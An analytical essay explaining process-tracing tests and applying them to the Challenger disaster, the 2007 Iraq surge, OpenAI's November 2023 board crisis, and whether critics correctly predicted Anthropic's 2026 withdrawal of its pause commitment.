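Failure rates alone put the chance that the missing penalty caused the pact's collapse anywhere between 29% and 71%. An investigator who can read the leader's emails and question its directors may narrow that range considerably. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means testing rival explanations of one case against the evidence each should have left. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, compares it to detective work. The investigator lists the suspects, works out what should have happened at each step if a given suspect were guilty, and looks for evidence that it did.

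An investigator who thinks of an explanation halfway through the files can still test it on the same case, as long as the test uses different evidence. Bennett notes that a doctor who suspects a rare illness because of one odd result orders another test for the same patient rather than testing a different one.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four standard tests. Each amounts to a pair of likelihood ratios, one for finding a clue and one for looking properly and not finding it. In the table, the explanation being tested is that the leader left the pact because it lost nothing by leaving. The observer starts 50% confident in this explanation, and the probabilities are invented.

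| Test | Clue | Probability of the clue if the explanation is true / false | Ratio if found (confidence afterwards) | Ratio if not found (confidence afterwards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The leader's executives had grumbled about the pact in public | 0.60 / 0.40 | 1.5 (60%) | 0.67 (40%) |
| Hoop | The leader left before any other firm did | 0.95 / 0.50 | 1.9 (66%) | 0.10 (9%) |
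| Smoking gun | A memo to the leader's board recommends leaving because there is no penalty | 0.30 / 0.02 | 15 (94%) | 0.71 (42%) |
| Doubly decisive | Complete minutes show the directors asking what leaving would cost, and voting to go once they hear "nothing" | 0.95 / 0.05 | 19 (95%) | 0.05 (5%) |

An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, so failing one weakens it much more than passing strengthens it. With a smoking-gun test, passing matters more. Finding the memo would strongly support the explanation, but not finding it would mean little, because lawyers often advise executives not to write such things down. A doubly decisive test is strong evidence whether the explanation passes or fails. Collier notes that single tests of this kind are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together can be as decisive. If the leader left first and the memo is found, and the two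 clues are independent, the combined ratio is 1.9 × 15 = 28.5 and confidence rises to 97%.

Early accounts of these tests assumed that a true explanation always produces the hoop clue and a false one never produces a smoking gun. Humphreys and Jacobs, in *Mixing Methods*, replace those certainties with probabilities, so the observer's starting confidence matters here too. Someone who was 95% sure that the missing penalty was to blame should still be 66% sure after learning that the leader had not left first. Someone who was 1% sure should be only 13% sure after reading the memo.

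Bennett also concludes from the same arithmetic that a clue can fit an explanation and still count against it if the clue fits a rival explanation better.

The numbers can look more precise than the investigator's knowledge is. The calculation requires a list of explanations that exclude one another and cover every possibility, and Bennett warns that nobody can be sure the list is complete. Writing out the calculation for every piece of evidence also soon becomes unmanageable. Fairfield and Charman (2017) reworked an earlier study of taxes on economic elites this way in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, but Bennett reports that even they advise against doing it for all the evidence in a case.

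The memo would show why the directors left, but not whether a fine of a given size would have kept them in. To judge that, the investigator still needs some general knowledge of how such firms respond to fines.

### The *Challenger* joint

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued against launching. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against the hot gas inside. The engineers warned that cold rubber would be slow to spring back into the gap that opened in a joint at ignition. They advised NASA to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, because that was the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Overnight temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing. One of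 the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had written six months earlier that a joint failure could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order". NASA's managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and the launch went ahead.

The engineers had named a flaw, predicted a failure and recommended an alternative. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found evidence of the failure in several independent sources. Launch film showed puffs of dark smoke coming from a joint in the right booster less than a second after ignition. Nearly a minute into the flight, a flame appeared at the same joint, and radio data showed the pressure in the right booster dropping below that in the left. Salvage crews later recovered pieces of the right booster from the Atlantic and found a hole burned through where the smoke had appeared.

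The wreckage was a hoop test, since an intact joint on the seabed would have ruled out the explanation. The smoke was close to a smoking-gun test, because trouble that began in the main engines, the fuel tank or the cargo would not explain why that joint smoked in the first second. The commission examined and rejected those possibilities.

None of this showed that the cold caused the accident, but the commission could find that out by experiment. It found that a compressed O-ring was five times as responsive in returning to its shape at 75°F as at 30°F. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, demonstrated the effect at a public hearing by squeezing a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp and dipping it in iced water. Engineers couldn't repeat the launch with that morning's winds and the same booster segments, but they could make more O-rings and joints and compare chilled ones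 with warm ones. Those tests were useful because a new O-ring behaves much as the old one did. AI firms would remember a failed pact, which could change how they behaved in a second one.

Earlier flights also suggested a link between cold and O-ring damage. Every launch below 61°F had left signs of heat damage on the O-rings, compared with four of the 21 launches in warmer weather. The engineers did not present this comparison that night. Their charts concentrated on flights with damage, and one of those was at 75°F, which made the link with cold look doubtful. Their warning was right, but they could have argued for it better.

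The evidence still supports some claims better than others. The joint almost certainly failed and destroyed the shuttle. The cold very likely contributed, although the commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to several things, including the exact dimensions of the parts and how the joint moved under load. Waiting for a warmer day would probably have saved the crew, but the damage at 75°F means that a warm launch would still have been risky. NASA later redesigned the joint, and no booster joint failed on any of the 110 flights that followed. Those flights are good evidence that the new joint worked, but they can't show how the old one would have performed on a mild afternoon in January 1986.

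It is much less clear why the managers overrode the engineers. The commission blamed a flawed decision process in which senior officials never heard about the objections. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that NASA had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, so the managers were following their usual rules when they approved the launch. Both accounts draw on the same documents and testimony, and nobody can rerun the meeting to test them.

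### Iraq in 2007

In January 2007 President Bush announced that about 30,000 more American troops would go to Iraq. As part of this "surge", a new commander, General David Petraeus, moved soldiers out of large fortified bases and told them to protect civilians directly. Minkov and Tikuisis (2017), in *Revisiting The 2007 Surge In Iraq*, record that Petraeus's predecessor, General George Casey, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had opposed sending more troops. Both believed that extra American forces would hold back the development of Iraq's own.

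American military deaths then fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 a month to around 500. In the 2008 presidential election, John McCain's campaign credited the surge, while Barack Obama's credited the Awakening. In the Awakening, Sunni tribes and insurgents turned against al-Qaida in Iraq and began working with the Americans, who paid them as local forces called the Sons of Iraq.

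*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) tests four explanations for the decline in violence in Iraq against one another: the surge alone, the Awakening alone, the two in combination, and sectarian cleansing, the idea that the killing stopped once Sunnis and Shiites no longer lived side by side. The researchers used 193,264 military records of violent incidents, each with a date and a place, and interviewed 70 coalition officers, who between them had served in 22 of the 25 districts that accounted for 90% of the incidents in 2006. This local detail let them treat Iraq as dozens of smaller cases instead of one.

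The cleansing explanation failed its hoop tests. If mixed neighbourhoods had been driving the war, most of the fighting should have been in mixed areas, but much of it was in the almost entirely Sunni province of Anbar. Violence also began to fall in Sunni areas eight months before it fell in mixed ones. In Baghdad, Shiite militias that had emptied a mixed neighbourhood of Sunnis used it as a base for attacking the Sunni neighbourhood next door, and they still had plenty of Sunni territory left to attack when the violence fell.

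Biddle and colleagues used four earlier attempts at an Awakening as a rough substitute for an Awakening without a surge. Between 2004 and early 2006, Sunni groups broke with al-Qaida four times, and none of the movements spread. At least three seem to have failed mainly because they could not withstand al-Qaida's revenge. One group, the Anbar People's Council, had broad support and included many former insurgents, but al-Qaida killed almost half of its founding elders and it disbanded within weeks. The Sons of Iraq faced similar attacks in 2007, but American troops often came to their defence.

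It was harder to tell whether the surge had reduced violence alone or together with the Awakening. Bennett describes the same difficulty in a murder inquiry with two suspects, where the detective needs evidence of collusion that would not also fit either suspect acting alone. Biddle and colleagues looked for such evidence in the timing of the fall in violence. If the surge was enough, violence in each area should already have been falling fast before the local Sons of Iraq formed, but if the surge needed their help, the fall should have sped up afterwards.

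Biddle and colleagues compared violence in 38 areas during the three months before and after the Awakening reached each one. Violence fell faster afterwards in 24 of them, or 63%. The average monthly decline rose from 2.5% of the area's peak violence to 5.8%. Only three areas clearly supported the view that the surge alone reduced violence, and the other 11 were ambiguous. If violence had kept falling at the earlier rate, Iraq would have been about as violent when the last surge troops left in July 2008 as it had been in mid-2006. They concluded that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary and that neither was sufficient.

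#### The objections

The following year the same journal printed two critical letters and a reply. Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues wrote one of the letters, in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*. They objected that the sample contained no area where the Sons of Iraq never formed, and that it left out Sadr City, the main Shiite stronghold in Baghdad. They also thought that fitting straight lines to jagged data had hidden earlier declines in violence. In eight of the 24 supporting areas, they said, violence was already falling before the Sons of Iraq appeared. If those eight are not counted as support, the share of supporting areas drops to 42%.

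Hagan and colleagues gave more of the credit to Muqtada al-Sadr, whose Shiite militia declared a ceasefire at the end of August 2007. Civilian deaths across Iraq fell by nearly half between August and September. The reply pointed out that a single bombing in August, in an area where the militia had no fighters, had killed more than 500 people. Without those deaths, the toll fell by 591 from July to August and by 462 from August to September, so the ceasefire no longer coincides with a sudden change. The reply also fairly objected to the handling of the eight areas, because Hagan and colleagues had re-examined only areas that supported the original finding. Their procedure could therefore lower the rate of support but never raise it.

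The other letter came from Lindsay and Long, who had both worked in Anbar. They accepted that the Awakening needed American help but denied that it needed more troops. Anbar had largely calmed down before the surge, and in one border district tribesmen and a single battalion of Marines had defeated al-Qaida in 2005. Biddle and colleagues answered that Anbar already had five times as many troops per head as Baghdad, so its experience hardly shows that reinforcements were unnecessary elsewhere.

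Minkov and Tikuisis reanalyzed the same incident records and reached a more radical conclusion. In 17 of the 38 areas, violence had peaked before Bush announced the surge. They also tested whether the faster decline after the Sons of Iraq formed could be due to chance. Using the original three-month figures, they found that a difference at least that large would appear about 27% of the time even if the Sons of Iraq had no effect. In their own comparisons, the difference was too uncertain to rely on over three to eight months, but not over nine to twelve. From this pattern they concluded that the war had turned in late 2006, and they called the surge "an unnecessary gambit".

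That goes further than their evidence. Areas vary so much that a real effect could easily fail to show up in a sample of 38. Seventeen areas is also fewer than half, and adding the four that peaked in January 2007 makes only a narrow majority. The national total of incidents did not start to fall until May 2007. Minkov and Tikuisis regard that spring's violence as a temporary spike, partly because more troops were there to fight, and believe the earlier decline would have continued without the extra troops. They may be right, but this too is a claim about something nobody observed. They also admit that they lack the data to say which of several developments in 2006 started the decline.

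#### What the records could not show

Several questions remained open. Nobody could separate the effect of the extra troops from that of the new methods, because Petraeus imposed the same methods everywhere as the troops arrived. Biddle and colleagues suspected that the methods mattered more but declined to claim it. Nobody had good evidence of al-Sadr's motives. He may have feared the Americans, a rival Shiite militia or the loss of control over his own men. The 70 interviews were all with coalition officers, who could say when insurgents changed sides but had only a partial view of why.

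The records weakened the popular story that the surge alone reduced the violence, which neither side in the 2013 exchange defended. They provided much less evidence about the plan the surge's opponents preferred. Lindsay and Long cite two officers who believed violence would have fallen just as far if Casey had stayed in command with the much smaller reinforcement he had asked for. Checking this would require areas where Casey's plan continued through 2007, and there were none.

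### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that employed the staff and raised the money. The directors' duty was to the charity's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive. Critics of this structure argue that the power existed only on paper. The company could not function without its staff and investors, who would resist any board that put their interests at risk. Many of these critics wrote after November 2023 and so can't claim to have predicted anything, but their explanation is specific enough to trace:

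1. **The board uses its power.** On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day.
2. **Investors resist.** Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend, it and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The board instead appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, on Sunday night.
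3. **The staff gain somewhere to go.** By Monday morning Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and OpenAI's staff understood that there would be jobs for them too.
4. **The staff threaten to leave.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board resigned.
5. **The board gives way.** Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

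Each step the explanation requires took place in the right order, so the explanation passes a hoop test. This evidence rules out some alternatives, such as the board simply changing its mind about Altman over the weekend. It does much less to rule out the main rival explanation, that the board had enough power and used it badly. The directors gave the staff almost no reasons, did not prepare their largest investor and had no permanent replacement ready. If they had published their evidence on the Friday, they might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

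The staff letter fits both explanations. Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. But they also complained in the letter that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations. A revolt on this scale was likely whether the structure or the handling was at fault, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

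The behaviour of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more revealing. He was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, but by Monday he had signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part. The prospect of losing the whole company can account for this reversal, but a lack of explanation can't, since he knew the board's reasons as well as anyone. His reversal favours the structural explanation only moderately, because he was also under personal pressure from colleagues and friends.

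Later accounts contained evidence for both sides. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman. It also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety. In testimony for a lawsuit in 2025, Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Together, these accounts support the view that the board mishandled the dismissal, though the new board had commissioned the review and did not publish it in full.

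Helen Toner, another of the four directors, gave a different reason for the secrecy in a 2024 interview. She said the board told almost nobody in advance because it expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine it once he found out. If that is true, the board's weakness partly caused the bad handling, so the two are not separate causes. A board that could count on its staff and investors would have had less reason to act in secret. But the board could still have explained itself on the Saturday, and Toner's account does not show why it didn't.

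The structure probably made the board easy to defeat, and the handling made the defeat quick. The but-for test is therefore inconclusive for both. A better-prepared board might still have lost, but more slowly, and even a clumsy board might have won if the staff had no other place to go.

OpenAI's later restructuring adds a little evidence. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which have legal authority over the charity. Under the arrangement completed that October, the nonprofit holds about 26% of the company and appoints its board, and investors' returns are no longer capped. SoftBank, a major investor, had made part of its funding depend on a restructuring by the end of the year.

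Critics can cite SoftBank's condition as the kind of investor pressure they had described, and defenders can reply that the nonprofit kept formal control. But it did so with help from state officials, whom staff and investors could not threaten to leave, which fits the critics' view that the board could not have held out alone. The new arrangement leaves the directors with the same kind of power they had in 2023, and nobody will know whether that power works until they use it against the wishes of the people who build and finance the models.

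### Why the joint was easier to judge than the board

The amount of evidence does not explain why one verdict was so much firmer than the others. Researchers studying Iraq had nearly 200,000 records and still disagreed about whether the surge was needed at all, while a few pieces of film and metal provided most of what the *Challenger* inquiry needed to reach its verdict.

| Case | What could be tested again | Main records | Rival causes |
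|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | The O-rings and the joint | Film, radio data and wreckage | Several, but they should have left different traces |
| Iraq | Nothing, though 38 areas allowed comparisons | Incident reports and interviews from one side | Several at once, some of which strengthened one another |
| OpenAI | Nothing | Public statements, a staff letter, later testimony | Two main ones, one of which may have helped to cause the other |

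Unlike camera footage, most of the OpenAI evidence comes from people who were defending what they had done, and the most useful records, such as the directors' messages over that weekend, are largely private. More documents would probably help there, but they would help less in Iraq. The troops, the new methods and the Sons of Iraq spread across the country within months of one another, so even perfect records would not show what each would have done without the others.

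The *Challenger* inquiry could also divide its question into parts. It could test the rubber on a bench and then ask whether a joint would leak if its rubber was slow to spring back. The closest thing the pact has to the rubber is the reasoning of the leader's directors. An investigator can read about that reasoning if someone wrote it down, but can't make the directors face the same decision again.

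Bennett notes that the designers of a programme, unlike historians, can decide in advance what evidence would show whether it is working as intended, and require the people running it to collect that evidence from the start. The pact could oblige any firm that considers leaving to record its reasons in minutes and file them with a third party. Bennett also warns that people learn to game such requirements. A firm that knew an inquiry would read its minutes might cite national security and not mention the lack of a penalty.

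## Were the critics of Anthropic's pause commitment right?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful AI models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Critics said nothing bound the company to this promise and competition would lead Anthropic to weaken it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise, and many of the critics said they had been right.

### What Anthropic promised

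Anthropic (2023) promised that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were strong enough. It made the promise in a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published document that ties further development of its models to stated safety measures. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its own models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left the details of ASL-4 for later.

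Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

Anthropic had two ways to get out of the policy's limits. First, its board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could elect some of the directors, although Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. Second, Anthropic could imagine loosening the limits substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

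*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the second exit soon widened. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

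### The argument in 2023

Defenders of the policy hoped that governments would turn it into law. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft it, argued that campaigners for a pause in AI development were asking for something vague, whereas a responsible scaling policy (RSP) specified when to stop and when to start again. He thought that companies would agree to an RSP more readily because its strictest conditions applied only to future models, and that once most companies had signed up, governments could force the rest to follow. He warned that this plan could fail at any step.

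Paul Christiano, who had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with the evaluation group now called METR, thought that very good ones might cut the risk from AI tenfold. Christiano was assuming international regulation as well as voluntary promises, and worried mainly about whether companies would adopt good policies and carry them out.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had also worked on the idea with METR. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once, but he feared a campaign would win only a partial pause. For instance, a government might ban large training runs while researchers kept improving their algorithms, and progress would then be faster when the ban ended. He thought a conditional pause could also attract people who doubted the danger was close. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had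 a financial interest in the company through her.

The AI policy researcher Akash Wasil criticized such policies in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (2023). He argued that governments should manage catastrophic risks, that the policies relied on tests nobody had invented, and that companies would break their promises under pressure. Suppose Company A needs two years to learn how to control its new system but believes Company B is two months behind. In such a race, Wasil wrote, "no company will be able to afford that amount of time". He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to develop AI, or at least to license the most advanced systems.

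Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where much of this debate took place, had similar doubts about promises that a company could rewrite. He and others wanted to persuade lawmakers that AI was already advancing too fast and that they should slow it down directly.

### Version 3.0

The policy met its first serious test in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest models were too weak to help with chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic didn't need to pause. Someone judging the policy that summer could reasonably have said it was working.

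On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards but no longer promised to pause whenever it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. It moved the most demanding measures, such as protecting its models from theft by government hackers, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

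An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a conditional promise to delay development. If Anthropic has a model that could dramatically speed up research, and clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, the company will delay further development until it can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. Anthropic will also delay if all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards and its own are worse. The appendix is still listed in the contents of the current version, 3.4, which took effect in July. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise to stop while others continued, which was the situation in Wasil's example.

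### The flaw and the prediction

Anyone who read the 2023 policy could confirm one part of the flaw, that the board could rewrite the policy and nobody outside the company could prevent it. The other part, that competition would lead the board to rewrite it, was a prediction about how people would behave.

The main prediction came true after 29 months, though not quite as Wasil had described. In his example, a safety test reveals a dangerous capability and the company breaks its own rules by continuing. Anthropic changed its rules before it reached that point. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation in which it paused while others raced ahead "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

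Some participants describe the change to Anthropic's pause commitment as a revision and others as a broken promise. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, had always expected the first version to change a great deal. The commenter aysja replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the commitment to pause. The 2023 text supports aysja's view, since readers of it were told to expect incremental changes and would hardly have expected this one. Habryka also recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that the company could not abandon its commitment when later tempted to.

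Wasil's complaint about missing tests has held up better than his account of how the promise would break. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

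This is useful evidence because the two sides had disagreed about it beforehand. Hubinger had written in 2023 that, with careful engineering, developers could test for dangerous capabilities "reliably and robustly". He meant tests of whether a model can do a given task, and those may well have worked. It was harder to decide how much danger it implied when a model passed. Under the policy, people had to settle that before they could say a model had crossed a threshold, and Wasil was right that nobody had an answer.

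### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic blamed ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that it could not achieve alone. It described the result as a collective action problem in which, if one careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

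Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, put more weight on mistakes in the design. Anthropic had chosen its future safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, without asking what it could achieve. He saw no way to protect its models from government hackers within a couple of years except by pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Everyone knew that declaring a model over the next threshold would trigger that pause. Karnofsky did not think his colleagues had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt great pressure to find that the models fell below the threshold. He said the company had long known that strong regulation was unlikely.

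The critics had a simpler explanation. Ruben Bloom, who had heard earlier assurances from Anthropic employees, said people had predicted years before that competitive pressure would erode such commitments. Other commenters pointed to the fortunes Anthropic's leaders stood to make.

These accounts overlap more than their authors suggest. The main design flaw Karnofsky describes is that the policy required a pause that would badly damage the company. A pause would do that mostly because rivals would continue, so this is partly the flaw the critics had named.

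To apply the but-for test, we have to imagine the same badly designed policy in an industry where other companies had made equally serious promises. In the appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay when it is safely ahead or when its rivals are careful, which suggests that it would have kept some promise to pause if competition had been weaker. Other changes would probably have happened anyway. For example, Anthropic had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid and would have had reason to replace them even without rivals. Competition was therefore probably a cause of the dropped promise, but not of the whole revision. The evidence is only moderate, because the appendix is another promise that requires no sacrifice until its conditions apply.

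The timing rules out the version of the critics' story in which Anthropic panicked over a rival's latest model in early 2026. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, recalls that staff could read early discussion of something similar that January. But competition was already intense in 2025, so Anthropic could still have been giving in to it. Drafts from that year might show whether the first complaints were about rivals or about unworkable rules, but they are private. Karnofsky's financial interest is also a reason for caution, since it is more comfortable for Anthropic to say that it learned from a poor design than that it gave in. The critics also had a reason to favor their own explanation, since it would vindicate their predictions.

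### The campaign that few people ran

The critics thought that the promise was weak and that people worried about AI should have pushed for a slowdown required by law. Habryka estimates that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety moved instead to a plan built on company commitments and the tests meant to trigger them. Another participant in the discussion thought he was overstating it.

Habryka and Karnofsky drew opposite lessons from the same disappointing political response. Habryka argued that lawmakers had shown even less interest in conditional rules than in direct ones, so the campaign for a slowdown should have started in 2023. Karnofsky replied that there had been far less political will for any kind of slowdown than he had hoped. He conceded that this counted against RSPs, but considered it "an even bigger update away from" movements that wanted an immediate pause. He had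 seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs.

Karnofsky and Habryka disagree partly because they had expected different things. Karnofsky had hoped for a consensus in favour of strict regulation, and it did not appear. Habryka said support for slowing AI was about what he had expected, or slightly better, so the weak regulation in February 2026 counted against Karnofsky's forecast but not his own. Habryka also thought a short pause in those years would not have done much good on its own, but would have made later pauses easier. He thought the ideal time to halt was at about the level of AI he expected in early 2027.

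Both also have to make assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Habryka must assume that lawmakers would have responded to a much larger campaign, that the people who went to work on tests and commitments could have run one well, and that it would not have ended in the partial pause Karnofsky feared. Karnofsky must assume that the low support he observed would have stayed low however hard people had campaigned. He seems to think that a conditional pause is easier to win support for, so its failure shows that an immediate pause would have done even worse. That is plausible, because anyone who wants AI development to stop now should also want it to stop when a model fails a safety test. But an immediate pause is a simpler demand, and voters can support a simple demand even when they ignore a complicated one.

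The record up to February 2026 does little to decide between Karnofsky and the critics. Suppose there was a 95% chance of weak regulation if campaigning can't move lawmakers, and an 85% chance if it can but few people tried. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones would be close together. An observer who began undecided and then saw weak regulation would end up 53% confident in Karnofsky's view.

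The promises may have changed the politics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, suggested that people had used them to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. If so, the low appetite that Karnofsky observed was partly a result of the strategy he was defending. Thomas answered that the promises were intended, and expected at the time, to make strict rules easier to pass, because lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter, argued that Amodei, as Anthropic's head, could have helped to create political will by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable.

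### What the old policy achieved

A promise that eventually fails can still do some good first, and Anthropic's defenders point to better safeguards, similar policies at other companies and new laws. The critics claimed that a campaign for a slowdown would have achieved more, so these benefits refute that claim only if such a campaign would have achieved less. The benefits also count only to the extent that they would not have happened anyway.

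The best evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic would not resist them as well as it does in the areas it chose to protect. He says that besides building classifiers, people had to fit them into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the models applied the same rules. These jobs fell to busy teams with other priorities, and a senior official responsible for the RSP could remind them that the company had made a public commitment. Karnofsky is still unsure that the result was worth the effort.

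He also thinks that most of the pressure came from having a public goal with the leadership's support, not from the threat of a pause. If that is right, Anthropic could have had the benefit without making the promise it later withdrew. One goal in the roadmap provides a small test. Anthropic aimed to develop an in-house method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But it had picked a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, so success was fairly likely even if non-binding goals create little pressure. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such goals will put much pressure on the company once they conflict with something it wants more.

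Anthropic's influence on other companies is harder to judge. Williams and Freund count 11 that have since adopted similar frameworks, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. That timing suggests influence, but Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it had drawn on METR's work and on proposals then emerging from governments in Britain, the European Union and the United States, which could have influenced the other companies too. Anthropic probably made the idea respectable sooner, but some of the 11 would surely have published something without Anthropic.

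The same problem affects the claim about laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all require leading developers to have frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Williams and Freund say the companies' policies served as a foundation for such rules. Karnofsky accepts that none of these rules comes close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious safeguards. The European code goes furthest, since it lets a company proceed only if the company has determined, under its own framework, that the risks are acceptable. Hubinger's plan depended on governments turning the policies into firm limits. In 2026 he said people should put less weight on the plan because he thought governments were extremely unlikely to do so.

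Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. They preferred an open admission to either. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, although for now the company would "effectively be grading its own homework". They added that if Anthropic really believes this is a collective action problem, it should be pressing harder for regulation. They thought that whether the change does more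 good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and on what other companies do.

### Credit for the forecast

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz awards "Bayes points" to everyone who said the commitments would not hold and takes points from those who said they would. Habryka could claim some of those points. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, the market probability was about zero.

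How much credit a doubter deserves depends on whose forecast we compare theirs with. Suppose a doubter had given a 90% chance that Anthropic would drop the promise within three years, and an employee who believed in the promise had given 30%. The outcome is then three times as probable on the doubter's view, which is some evidence for that view. But Karnofsky had expected major changes all along. If he would have said 80%, the outcome is only slight evidence for the doubters' view over his.

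Some doubters were also applying a general rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, could recall only one exception to the pattern that they abandon safety promises when keeping them would require a real sacrifice. If the rule is that reliable, someone could have used it to predict the fate of the RSP without reading it. That prediction would still have been useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the promise or to take a job at Anthropic because of it, but it is less impressive as an analysis of this policy than Wasil's point about the tests.

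Yudkowsky asked people to "tally only how things end up" and to ignore hopeful signs along the way. This is sensible when the hopeful sign is a new promise. But without a set date for the final tally, a cynic can count every broken promise immediately and put off counting the ones that companies have kept so far.

### How the verdict changed during 2026

Later events have made the question harder to judge, mostly by changing the politics that both sides had been arguing about. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies agreed.

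These events partly favour Habryka. They show that support for slowing AI could grow quickly, even inside the companies, though Karnofsky had allowed that the mood of February might change. They do not show that a campaign in 2023 would have produced the same support, because AI had since become far more capable and given people new reasons to worry. Support among politicians also remained limited, as the voluntary White House accord showed.

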